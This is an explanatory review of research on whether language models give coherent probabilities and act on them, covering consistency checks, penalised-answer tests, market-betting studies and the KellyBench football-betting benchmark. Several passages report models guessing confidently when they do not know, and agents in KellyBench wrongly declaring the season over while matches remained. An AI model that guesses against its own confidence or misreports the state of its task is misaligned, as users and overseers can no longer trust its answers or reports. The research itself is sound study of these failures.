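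Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. Averaging several answers would reduce GLM's gap, which mostly changed with the wording, but would not remove Gemini's, which persisted. Longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent answers, either across models or within a single model.

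### Consistency checks for forecasters

Forecasts of news events are harder to test this way, because researchers must write questions with exact logical links between them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* for two sets of questions, one from forecasting websites and one generated from news articles. They tested the forecasts against ten rules of probability, and had language models write the related questions and check their logic. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups of questions, with each question asked separately.

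They also measured the profit that a bettor could guarantee, but with a different betting scheme, in which errors near 0% and 100% lose more money. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 50% and 60%, or of 89% and 1%. Both pairs miss 100% by 10 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives them the same score, while this one gives the second pair a score more than five times as high. That is sensible if the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%, as it often does with rare disasters.

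The researchers counted a check as failed if the contradiction was at least as bad as 50% and 60%. The table shows results for five of the ten checks, with failure rates for OpenAI's o1-mini on the website questions. The correlations compare inconsistency with Brier scores across all the forecasters, so a high value means inconsistent forecasters also tended to be inaccurate.

| Rule | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
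|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than anything it implies | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The law of total probability | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Of these five rules, the multiplication rule in the fourth row was by far the best guide to accuracy. This may be because a forecaster can't satisfy it by answering 50% to everything. Those answers satisfy the rules about opposites, rewording and total probability, but the multiplication rule requires half of 50%, which is 25%. The correlations come from a small number of forecasters, all from 2024, and arise partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

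Potash found that larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This finding and the weak result for total probability can both hold, because Potash compared one model's answers with one another, while Paleka and colleagues compared whole forecasters. A contradiction can be a good warning about a particular answer even if the number of contradictions is a poor way to rank models. But it doesn't show which answer is wrong, since Potash found that replacing the direct estimate with the weighted average brought it closer to the truth less than half the time.

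### Objections to the betting test

The threat of losing money is a poor reason to be coherent. Nobody is making these bets, and a model could refuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that an incoherent person might profit, since a generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and guarantee them a win.

A better reason to want coherent probabilities goes back to Ramsey, who objected that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how someone presented the options. That is a flaw even if no opponent exploits it. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a bet that *z* falls between −1 and 1 breaks even at a probability of 80%. A user who asks the model about the whole range gets 81.67% and should take the bet. One who asks about the two halves and adds the answers gets 78.33% and should decline the same bet.

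How much a contradiction matters depends on its size. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit of 0.2% is smaller than any real bookmaker's margin, and a contradiction that small would change a decision only when the break-even probability was very close to the model's answer. The irrelevant remarks can raise the gap to around two points, which would change decisions more often. With Mistral's gap of 20 points, the wording of a question could decide many bets.

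Another objection is that separate sessions may not amount to one forecaster. A person who quotes inconsistent prices can notice and correct them, but a model in a new session has no access to its earlier answers, so the bettor may be exploiting many short-lived forecasters, none of which has contradicted itself. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the question of belief by treating coherence as a property of the answers. Their data also support a stronger reply. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so its contradictions are mostly stable features of the model rather than accidents of comparing sessions.

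The contradiction may still come from how confidence is measured. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model for the probability that each of its different answers to a factual question was right. Only one answer could be right, but the probabilities added up to about 600% on average. Confidence measured by agreement among 16 answers adds up to 100% automatically, but it was inconsistent in another way. On 31% of two-step questions, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone, even when it was given the answer to the first step. Some of these failures may be noise, because an agreement rate from 16 answers can easily be off by 12 points. Matta and colleagues accept that the failures could reflect either incoherent beliefs or a method that fails to capture the model's actual beliefs,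 but they argue that the numbers are unsafe to use as probabilities either way.

### Coherent and wrong

The most serious objection is that coherent forecasts can still be wrong, like the certainty that every share will rise by 150%. But incoherence guarantees some unnecessary error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that gets a better total score whatever happens. This holds for the Brier score and every other continuous, strictly proper scoring rule.

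In their example, a forecaster gives 95% to one event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. Suppose these are a candidate winning an election by at least five points and winning by at least one. Changing both forecasts to 75% lowers the total penalty, which is the sum of the two squared errors, whatever happens:

| Result | Penalty for 95% and 55% | Penalty for 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by five points or more | 0.205 | 0.125 |
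| Wins by at least one point but less than five | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Wins by less than one point, or loses | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. The best correction to the three probabilities in Andrews and Sarkar's example lowers the average Brier score by about 0.0001. The guarantee also applies only to the total score. If the 55% was a good forecast and the 95% a bad one, moving both to 75% makes the good forecast worse.

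That may be why Paleka and colleagues had little success when they tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their program generated questions related to the one it had to answer, collected GPT-4o mini's forecasts, and replaced them with the consistent set that a bettor would use to bet against the originals. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

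Revising forecasts for consistency improved accuracy more when the model could also read the reasoning behind them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the news and forecast groups of related questions one at a time. They fine-tuned a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each, and revise them. On questions released after the smaller model's training, contradictions fell by 82% to 90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the score by 2.8%, less than the 6.6% from averaging ten forecasts of the same question. A language model asked to reconcile the forecasts without fine-tuning made them perfectly consistent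 but 4% less accurate than the originals.

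## Whether decisions follow from stated probabilities

A model can state a sensible probability and then make a decision that doesn't follow from it. To test for this, researchers compare the model's decision with the one its stated probability implies. A model can pass this test even when its probability is wrong. If it states 95% confidence and takes a bet that breaks even at 90%, it has acted consistently, even if its real chance of winning was 50%.

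### Answering as a bet

Researchers can turn any question with a known answer into a bet. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −*k*, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering therefore breaks even when the probability of being right is *k*/(1 + *k*).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the other end. They choose a confidence level *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The break-even probability is then

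[*t*/(1 − *t*)] / [1 + *t*/(1 − *t*)] = *t*,

so answering pays only when the model's confidence is above *t*. The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
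| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing can only help a model's score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer and how confident the model should be before it answers. Testers could then check whether a model withholds more answers as this confidence threshold rises, without asking it for a probability.

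### Pure gambling and real questions

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exam questions with four options and told them how many points they would gain for a right answer and lose for a wrong one. In the riskiest of the four main settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so answering breaks even at an 89% chance of being right. In the safest, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. Answering then breaks even at 11%, so a random guess, with a 25% chance of being right, is worth making.

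The researchers also tried an extreme setting in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could never improve the score, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. Answering was risky, since GPT-4o got only about half of these questions right. When the researchers kept the payoffs but replaced the exam question with a plain gamble on one of four boxes, the same models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

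Wu and colleagues conclude that the models could weigh payoffs but had trouble doing so while also answering a question and judging their confidence. They tried two ways of separating these steps, a single prompt that listed them and a chain of separate prompts. In the chain, the model answered the question, estimated the chance that its answer was right, and then used that estimate and the payoffs to decide whether to submit the answer. The table shows the average scores in the riskiest of the main settings.

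| Method | Medical exam questions | General exam questions | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Steps listed in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Steps in separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |
| Refusing every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Separate prompts helped far more than a list of steps. They also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA. But the average model would have done about as well or better by refusing every question, as shown in the last row, which follows from the scoring rule.

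Separate prompts also made the models calculate expected values much more often. In one sample response, a model with 95% confidence calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, and answered. In another, with the same confidence and payoffs, the model skipped the calculation and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain.

In the safest setting, separate prompts lowered the average GPQA score from 0.41 to 0.36, because the models refused questions on which a random guess would have raised their expected score. The researchers recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases.

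### When the penalty rises a thousandfold

If models weighed payoffs properly, they would abstain more often as the penalty for a wrong answer increased. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The break-even probability rises from 9% to 99% over that range, but the models abstained about as rarely at the highest penalty as at the lowest. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

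The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. It shouldn't have, because the penalty for a mistake doesn't affect how likely the mistake is, but the researchers present the lack of change as another failure to respond to risk.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, the models' decisions often contradicted their stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions consistent with that confidence ranged from 12% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some contradictions were minor, such as answering with 95% confidence when the break-even point was 99%. The average gap between confidence and the break-even point, counting consistent decisions as zero, was 2.5 percentage points for a Qwen reasoning model and 37 points for GPT-5 nano.

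Wang and colleagues then applied the break-even rule to each model's stated confidence and recalculated the scores. Every model's score improved. GPT-5 nano's score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The researchers conclude that the models' confidence is often useful but the models fail to use it.

The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A model that answers nearly everything and is usually wrong will gain from almost any rule that makes it abstain more, even if its confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. On this exam, the models' calibration errors ranged from 47 to 85 points. None scored above zero even with the rule, so all of them would have done better by abstaining every time.

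*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly reports that models almost never declined number puzzles beyond their ability, despite explicit instructions to do so. This was true even at a difficulty level where Qwen3-8B failed more than 65% of the time.

### Betting on the wrong side

A model can act on a probability by betting as well as by abstaining. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models $100 to bet against a market. The first bets were on a fair coin. If the market puts heads at 25%, a bettor can pay 25 cents for a bet worth 50 cents on average, and should stake everything on heads to maximise expected winnings. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly, and only the small model Gemma ever chose the wrong side.

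The researchers then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They asked each model for a probability, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more often than not.

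The market's probability is also evidence, so a sensible bettor might revise an estimate after seeing it. Revising it could justify a smaller bet, but doesn't easily explain a bet on the other side. Suppose a model's estimate is 40% and the market's is 20%. If the model revises its estimate partway towards the market's, the new estimate is still above 20%, and "yes" is still the better bet.

The models may instead have bet on the more likely outcome without comparing its probability with its price. If "yes" has a 40% chance, "no" is more likely, but a bet on "no" that costs 80 cents is worth only 60 on average. The coin test can't detect this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. The models' mistakes seem to have been systematic, since they chose the same side about 90% of the time whether the researchers asked them to maximise expected money or to be more cautious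 about large losses.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. A consistent model would search more often when it was less confident. Most models did this to some extent, but Mistral's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it searched.

Pal and colleagues found that better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across their experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with accuracy. Both figures are imprecise because each comparison included at most seven models, but they give little reason to assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its probabilities.

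### A test without set payoffs

All these tests assume that the model should care about the points or dollars in the prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption. The researchers gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a condition. In a separate session, the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks.

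Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 20 of them. If the 30% reflects everything the model has picked up about their risk, those 20 should have the disease about as often as the other 80. If they have it more often, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. The researchers also checked whether higher stated probabilities made the model more likely to diagnose the disease.

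They prove that without knowing a model's preferences, no one can test more than these two checks from its answers. If the answers pass both, some roughly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have given them. Passing doesn't prove that the model believes those probabilities, and the tests couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first check, but some failures were small. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. Llama on children with fever was the only combination that clearly failed the second check.

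These results are more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues, but both can be right. A model that answers whenever its confidence is above 30% would pass the second check, because it applies a consistent threshold, but it would lose heavily when the penalty is so large that it should answer only above 99%. Models may therefore follow their probabilities fairly well while ignoring the payoffs they are given.

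### Accepting work when failure costs money

A model can also bet on its own ability before it tries a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for a failure, so accepting it broke even at a 50% chance of success. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all.

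Before each decision, the models stated their chance of success. All of them were overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time, although its stated confidence had fallen much less than its acceptance rate.

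For each model, Barkan and colleagues found the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models decide roughly rationally given their stated probabilities, and lose money because those probabilities are too high.

The models were also risk-averse. By the *t*/(1 − *t*) formula, a model that accepts bets only above 70% acts as if losing a dollar were 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as gaining one is good. This caution is useful for an overconfident model because it offsets some of the overconfidence.

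The evidence of rationality has two weaknesses. The researchers fitted the thresholds after seeing the decisions, and if a model accepts nearly every contract, its decisions will fit some threshold almost perfectly, however it made them. Each model also wrote its probability just before its decision in the same reply, which may have made the two agree more.

### How often leading models guess

The most recent public figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. Under the scoring described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer scores 0. Answering therefore has a positive expected score when a model's confidence is above 50%. The prompt includes a statement that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong,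 but not the penalty for a wrong answer.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right but had a guessing rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8; it got 36% right but guessed less.

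Guessing rates still differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the harder version released in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and its guessing rate was about 69%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. In a November post, the company gave a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

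Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, although its figures imply that it got only about 59% of the questions right. Whether it is a better choice than Fable depends on the penalty for a mistake. The table applies other penalties to the two models' existing answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 (the test's own rule) | 54 | 46 |
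| 3 | about 45 | about 2 |
| 9 | about 18 | about −130 |

Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated a higher penalty, but the experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest it might still abstain too little.

A model can have a high guessing rate and still bet well. Suppose a model is 60% confident about each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Under this scoring it should answer all of them, since its net score of 20 beats the zero it would get by abstaining. But its guessing rate is 100%, because it abstained on none of the 40 it got wrong. A very low rate can mean that a model is too cautious. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest guessing rate but not one of the three highest net scores, so it either knows less than the top three models or withholds too many right answers. The test doesn't collect probabilities, so it can't distinguish a model that answers despite low confidence from one that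 is overconfident.

### Why models don't act on their probabilities

One explanation is that training rewards models for answering. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise models for tests that don't penalise wrong guesses, which would produce models that answer however large the penalty. The large differences between companies and OpenAI's rapid improvement also suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train models. Some incentives have changed. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now gives 10% of the weight in its overall ranking to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing. But a habit of answering can't explain why models refused questions when wrong answers carried no penalty, or why they bet on the wrong side of a market.

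The failure to combine skills explains more of these mistakes, and the success of separate prompts supports this explanation. But with separate prompts, the model has already answered the question by the last step and only has to decide on a gamble. That would also help a model with a strong habit of answering questions, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The stated confidence may also never have been a belief that guides the model's actions. Kumaran found that confidence predicts commitment better than correctness, so the number may not be purely an estimate of being right. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that changes in a model's stated beliefs during reasoning did not consistently explain changes in the action it favoured. When the researchers inserted the start of the reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed the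 inserted reasoning.

This could explain the bets on Metaculus questions, but not the models' indifference to penalties. Raising the break-even point from 9% to 99% should make a model abstain more, whatever its real confidence, unless it is nearly certain of almost every answer or already abstains on nearly everything. The models that Wang and colleagues tested rarely abstained, and being nearly certain about questions they usually got wrong would itself be a serious fault. The models' flat abstention rates therefore suggest that they have trouble using payoffs, whether because of their training or because combining the steps is difficult.

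The newest models may have less of this problem. Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra handled a bet much as it handled the same decision stated as a threshold, while weaker models did not. Developers can also fine-tune models to act on their confidence. If a model lacks this training, a user can ask it for a probability and apply the break-even rule separately. But the rule can't correct an overconfident estimate. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model that gives a probability of 95% should answer under the rule. If it is right only 70% of the time, it loses 2 points per answer on average.

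## How much to stake, bet after bet

With the break-even rule, a bettor can decide whether to take a bet but not how much to put on it. Staking everything on every favourable bet almost guarantees ruin, while staking very little makes the bankroll grow slowly. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run.

### Kelly staking

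Suppose a bet wins with probability *p* and has net odds of *r*, which means that a winning bettor gains *r* pounds for every pound staked. Someone who stakes a fraction *f* of the bankroll multiplies it by 1 + *rf* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Because the results multiply, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

*g* = *p* ln(1 + *rf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

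Setting the derivative to zero gives the stake with the highest growth:

*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*.

The top of the fraction is the expected profit per pound staked. If it is zero or negative, the best stake is nothing.

At even odds, *r* is 1, so a bettor with a 55% chance of winning should stake 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of the bankroll. The expected log growth is 0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9, or about 0.5% per bet. Someone who wins 55 of 100 such bets turns £100 into about £165.

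If the true chance is only 50%, the same stake loses about 0.5% per bet, because a win and a loss together leave 1.1 × 0.9, or 99%, of the money. Someone who wins 50 of the 100 bets ends up with about £61. Each bet is now fair, so the average bankroll across many bettors stays at £100, but most bettors slowly lose money while a few lucky ones keep the average up.

The table shows how growth per bet depends on the stake and the true chance of winning. The bettor believes the chance is 55% in every case.

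| Share of bankroll staked | True chance 55% | True chance 52.5% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (quarter Kelly) | +0.22% | +0.09% | −0.03% |
| 5% (half Kelly) | +0.38% | +0.13% | −0.13% |
| 10% (full Kelly) | +0.50% | 0.00% | −0.50% |
| 20% (double Kelly) | −0.01% | −1.03% | −2.04% |

A bettor who overestimates the advantage by a factor of two gets no growth from staking the full amount the Kelly formula recommends. Staking half that amount keeps three quarters of the growth if the estimate is right, and loses only a quarter as much as full Kelly if there is no advantage. Many bettors therefore use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed fraction of the recommended amount. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, used fractional Kelly to limit the harm from wrong estimates.

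### Closer to the truth than the market

A good forecast is worth money only if it is better than the one behind the odds. If the odds include no margin, a Kelly bettor's expected growth is

*g* = *D*(market) − *D*(bettor),

where *D* measures how far a set of probabilities is from the true ones. For true probabilities *p*\* and a forecast *x*, *D* is the sum of *p*\* ln(*p*\*/*x*) over the possible outcomes.

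Suppose the market puts an event at 50% and the true chance is 55%. A bettor who estimates 60% bets on the correct side, but stakes 20% of the bankroll each time and makes nothing in the long run, because that estimate is about as far from the truth as the market's.

The bookmaker's margin further raises the accuracy a bettor needs. At decimal odds of 1.90 instead of 2.00, a bettor who correctly estimates a 55% chance should stake 5% of their bankroll instead of 10%, and growth falls from 0.50% to 0.11% per bet. A bettor who correctly estimates 52% has a better estimate than a market at 50% but would still lose money on average, because these odds break even at 52.6%.

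### A season of football betting

Grady and colleagues released KellyBench in April 2026 to test whether models could do all of this over a long series of bets. Each run simulates the 2023–24 English Premier League season over 120 matchdays. The model starts with £220. On each matchday, it sees the fixtures and bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off, and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or on whether the match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and new player statistics.

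The researchers tell the model to base its bets on a systematic method instead of instinct. It can write and run programs but has no internet access. Its data includes match results since 1993, odds since 2002 and player statistics since 2008. A run takes 500 to 1,000 actions with these tools and costs about $2,000 for a model like GPT-5.4.

The reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, which Kelly staking maximises on average. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single run that loses the whole bankroll outweighs any number of profitable ones.

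Five models each played the season five times:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Log loss compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | +0.068 |
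| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance. Luck also played a large part within runs. In its best run, GPT-5.4 won £77.76 from one bet at decimal odds of 10.0, slightly more than its profit for the whole season.

The models had to bet at least a penny on every matchday. A model that bet only this minimum would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, or about 0.5%, and finished ahead of all five averages. One GPT-5.4 run worked out that its forecasts were no better than the closing odds, and then made penny bets on 60% of the matchdays.

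The last column of the table gives log loss, which is the average of −ln(*x*), where *x* is the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the market, and Grady and colleagues conclude that poor prediction was the main cause of the losses. Models bet where they disagree with the odds, and their mistakes are likely to be largest in those matches, so the comparison may make their forecasts look worse than they were over the whole season. It still helps explain the losses, because the mistakes in those matches are the ones that cost money.

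The first match of the season shows how a bad probability leads to a bad stake. In one run, Opus 4.6's statistical model gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions. The odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. Full Kelly staking would have put about 32% of the bankroll on Burnley. Opus used quarter Kelly and staked £17. It also staked £11 on two other bets on the match, and lost all three. It then blended its own estimates with the bookmakers' odds to make new forecasts. The bankroll fell to £135 but recovered to £219.

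### Plans that models did not carry out

Poor forecasts explain why the models lost money, but many of the largest losses came from failing to follow a plan. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the model used no principled method for sizing its bets, and in seven it wrote code for Kelly staking and never used it.

Kimi K2.5 was the most extreme case. It wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function, but the function never set a stake because the model kept making errors in its commands. It sent the same broken command about 50 times in a row. A malformed command then staked 98% of its bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton.

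GLM-5 was better at finding its mistakes than at fixing them. In one run it reviewed its own performance three times and correctly blamed a fixed 25% chance of a draw and too much weight on home advantage, but it corrected neither. In another, it found that it had no Premier League data on Luton, who had last played in the top division in 1992, and decided to skip their matches. But it kept betting on the other two promoted teams, for which its data were also poor. In 22 of the 25 runs, the models had no general method for handling promoted teams.

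Opus 4.6 also identified some of its forecasts for promoted teams as implausible but followed them anyway. To discourage models from using remembered results, the researchers had warned them that they would be banned and lose their bankroll if they did not follow a rules-based strategy. Opus 4.6 may have interpreted this as forbidding it to overrule its own forecasts, although it could have added a rule for promoted teams.

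In eight runs, models wrote that the season was over while matches remained. Kimi K2.5 did so 39 times in one run as its money fell from £220 to £40.

Grady and colleagues also found that runs in which the model kept updating its methods during the season lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which it never did. The stronger models updated more often, so this doesn't show that updating caused the difference.

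### Expert advice and better tools

To judge the strategies separately from the results, the researchers asked people who had worked at quantitative betting funds to help write a marking scheme. Its 45 criteria are worth 52 points in total. For example, a model gets one point for full Kelly staking and two for fractional Kelly. It also gets credit for tracking how teams' abilities change and for checking that an apparent advantage isn't due to chance.

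Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 22.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, with 8.8%. About 8% of runs with 11 to 18 points ended in ruin, compared with about 55% of those with five or fewer. Some of this relationship is built in, because the scheme gives points for careful staking, which also prevents ruin.

To try to improve Opus 4.6's results, the researchers then gave it a research report and more than 30 papers on sports prediction and betting. In a separate test, they ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of their own software. Neither change improved its average bankroll. Opus read the report but not all of the papers, and its strategy score did not rise.

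Giving Opus the marking scheme had a larger effect. Its strategy score rose to 55.0% and its average loss fell to 0.7%, although it still did not follow every instruction. Each test had only three runs, and Opus's original five runs ranged from a loss of 44.7% to a gain of 21.5%, so the improvement in returns could be luck. The higher strategy score is better evidence that Opus could have used more advanced methods than it did on its own.

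For comparison, a person with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week on the task and made 5.1%, with a strategy score of 73.1%. This person designed about 260 possible inputs to the forecasts but kept fewer than ten after applying strict criteria. Several inputs worked well over a few seasons but failed in the final test on past data. A deep-learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. The Dixon–Coles model, a standard statistical model of football scores from 1997, lost 15.4%. Grady and colleagues write in one passage that it outperformed all the language models, but by their own figures it beat only three of the five.

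### What one season can establish

The human results are weak evidence that the market was beatable. The successful bettor made only 39 bets, and the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money according to that person's own probabilities. All the models played the same season, so an unusual run of results could have affected them all. When the researchers simulated further seasons from Opus 4.6's daily results, about a third ended in profit.

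The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% could also explain some of the losses. A bettor with no special knowledge loses an average of about 5p for every pound staked. If that bettor staked 1% of the starting bankroll on each of 115 bets, the average number that GPT-5.4 placed, they would expect to lose about 6% of the bankroll. GPT-5.4's 7.9% loss is not much worse. The margin can't explain Kimi's 89.6% loss unless Kimi also staked far too much.

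The models' data may not have contained enough information to beat the odds. They had no tracking data on players' movements, and the closing odds could reflect injury and line-up news that the models lacked. Grady and colleagues reply that the models barely used the player statistics they had, and that a bettor can start from the odds and adjust them, as Benter did. Their reply shows that the models could have forecast better, but not that they could have made a profit.

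A model could still do well without beating the market. The Kelly stake is zero when a bettor has no advantage, and penny bets came close to that. The results are therefore good evidence that these models overestimated their advantage and staked too much, even if no strategy could have made money from the data.

Models tested on past events may already know the results. These models' training data extended past the end of the season, and GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but that it had to rely on its forecasting model instead. The researchers found no sign that models secretly used such knowledge. Using it should have raised their returns, so memory is unlikely to explain their losses. Memory would be a much more serious problem if a later model made a profit.

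The five models date from early 2026, and their companies have since released stronger ones. An earlier version of the benchmark also included Grok 4.20 and Arcee Trinity, but the researchers dropped them because both models struggled to complete a season. Newer models may well avoid broken commands and premature endings, but they would still have to find an advantage over the odds or recognise that they had none.

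### Slot machines

In KellyBench, a model might stake too much because it overestimates its chances. That explanation is less plausible for a slot machine with known odds. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six small or older models a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar staked lost ten cents on average. With net odds of 2, the Kelly formula gives (0.6 − 0.7)/2, or −5% of the bankroll, so the best choice was not to play.

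Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model could choose a stake from $5 to $100. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, one for each combination of five optional additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout, and the chance of winning. They ran 1,600 games for each model in each version.

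| Model | Bankruptcies with $10 bets | Bankruptcies when the model chose the stake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
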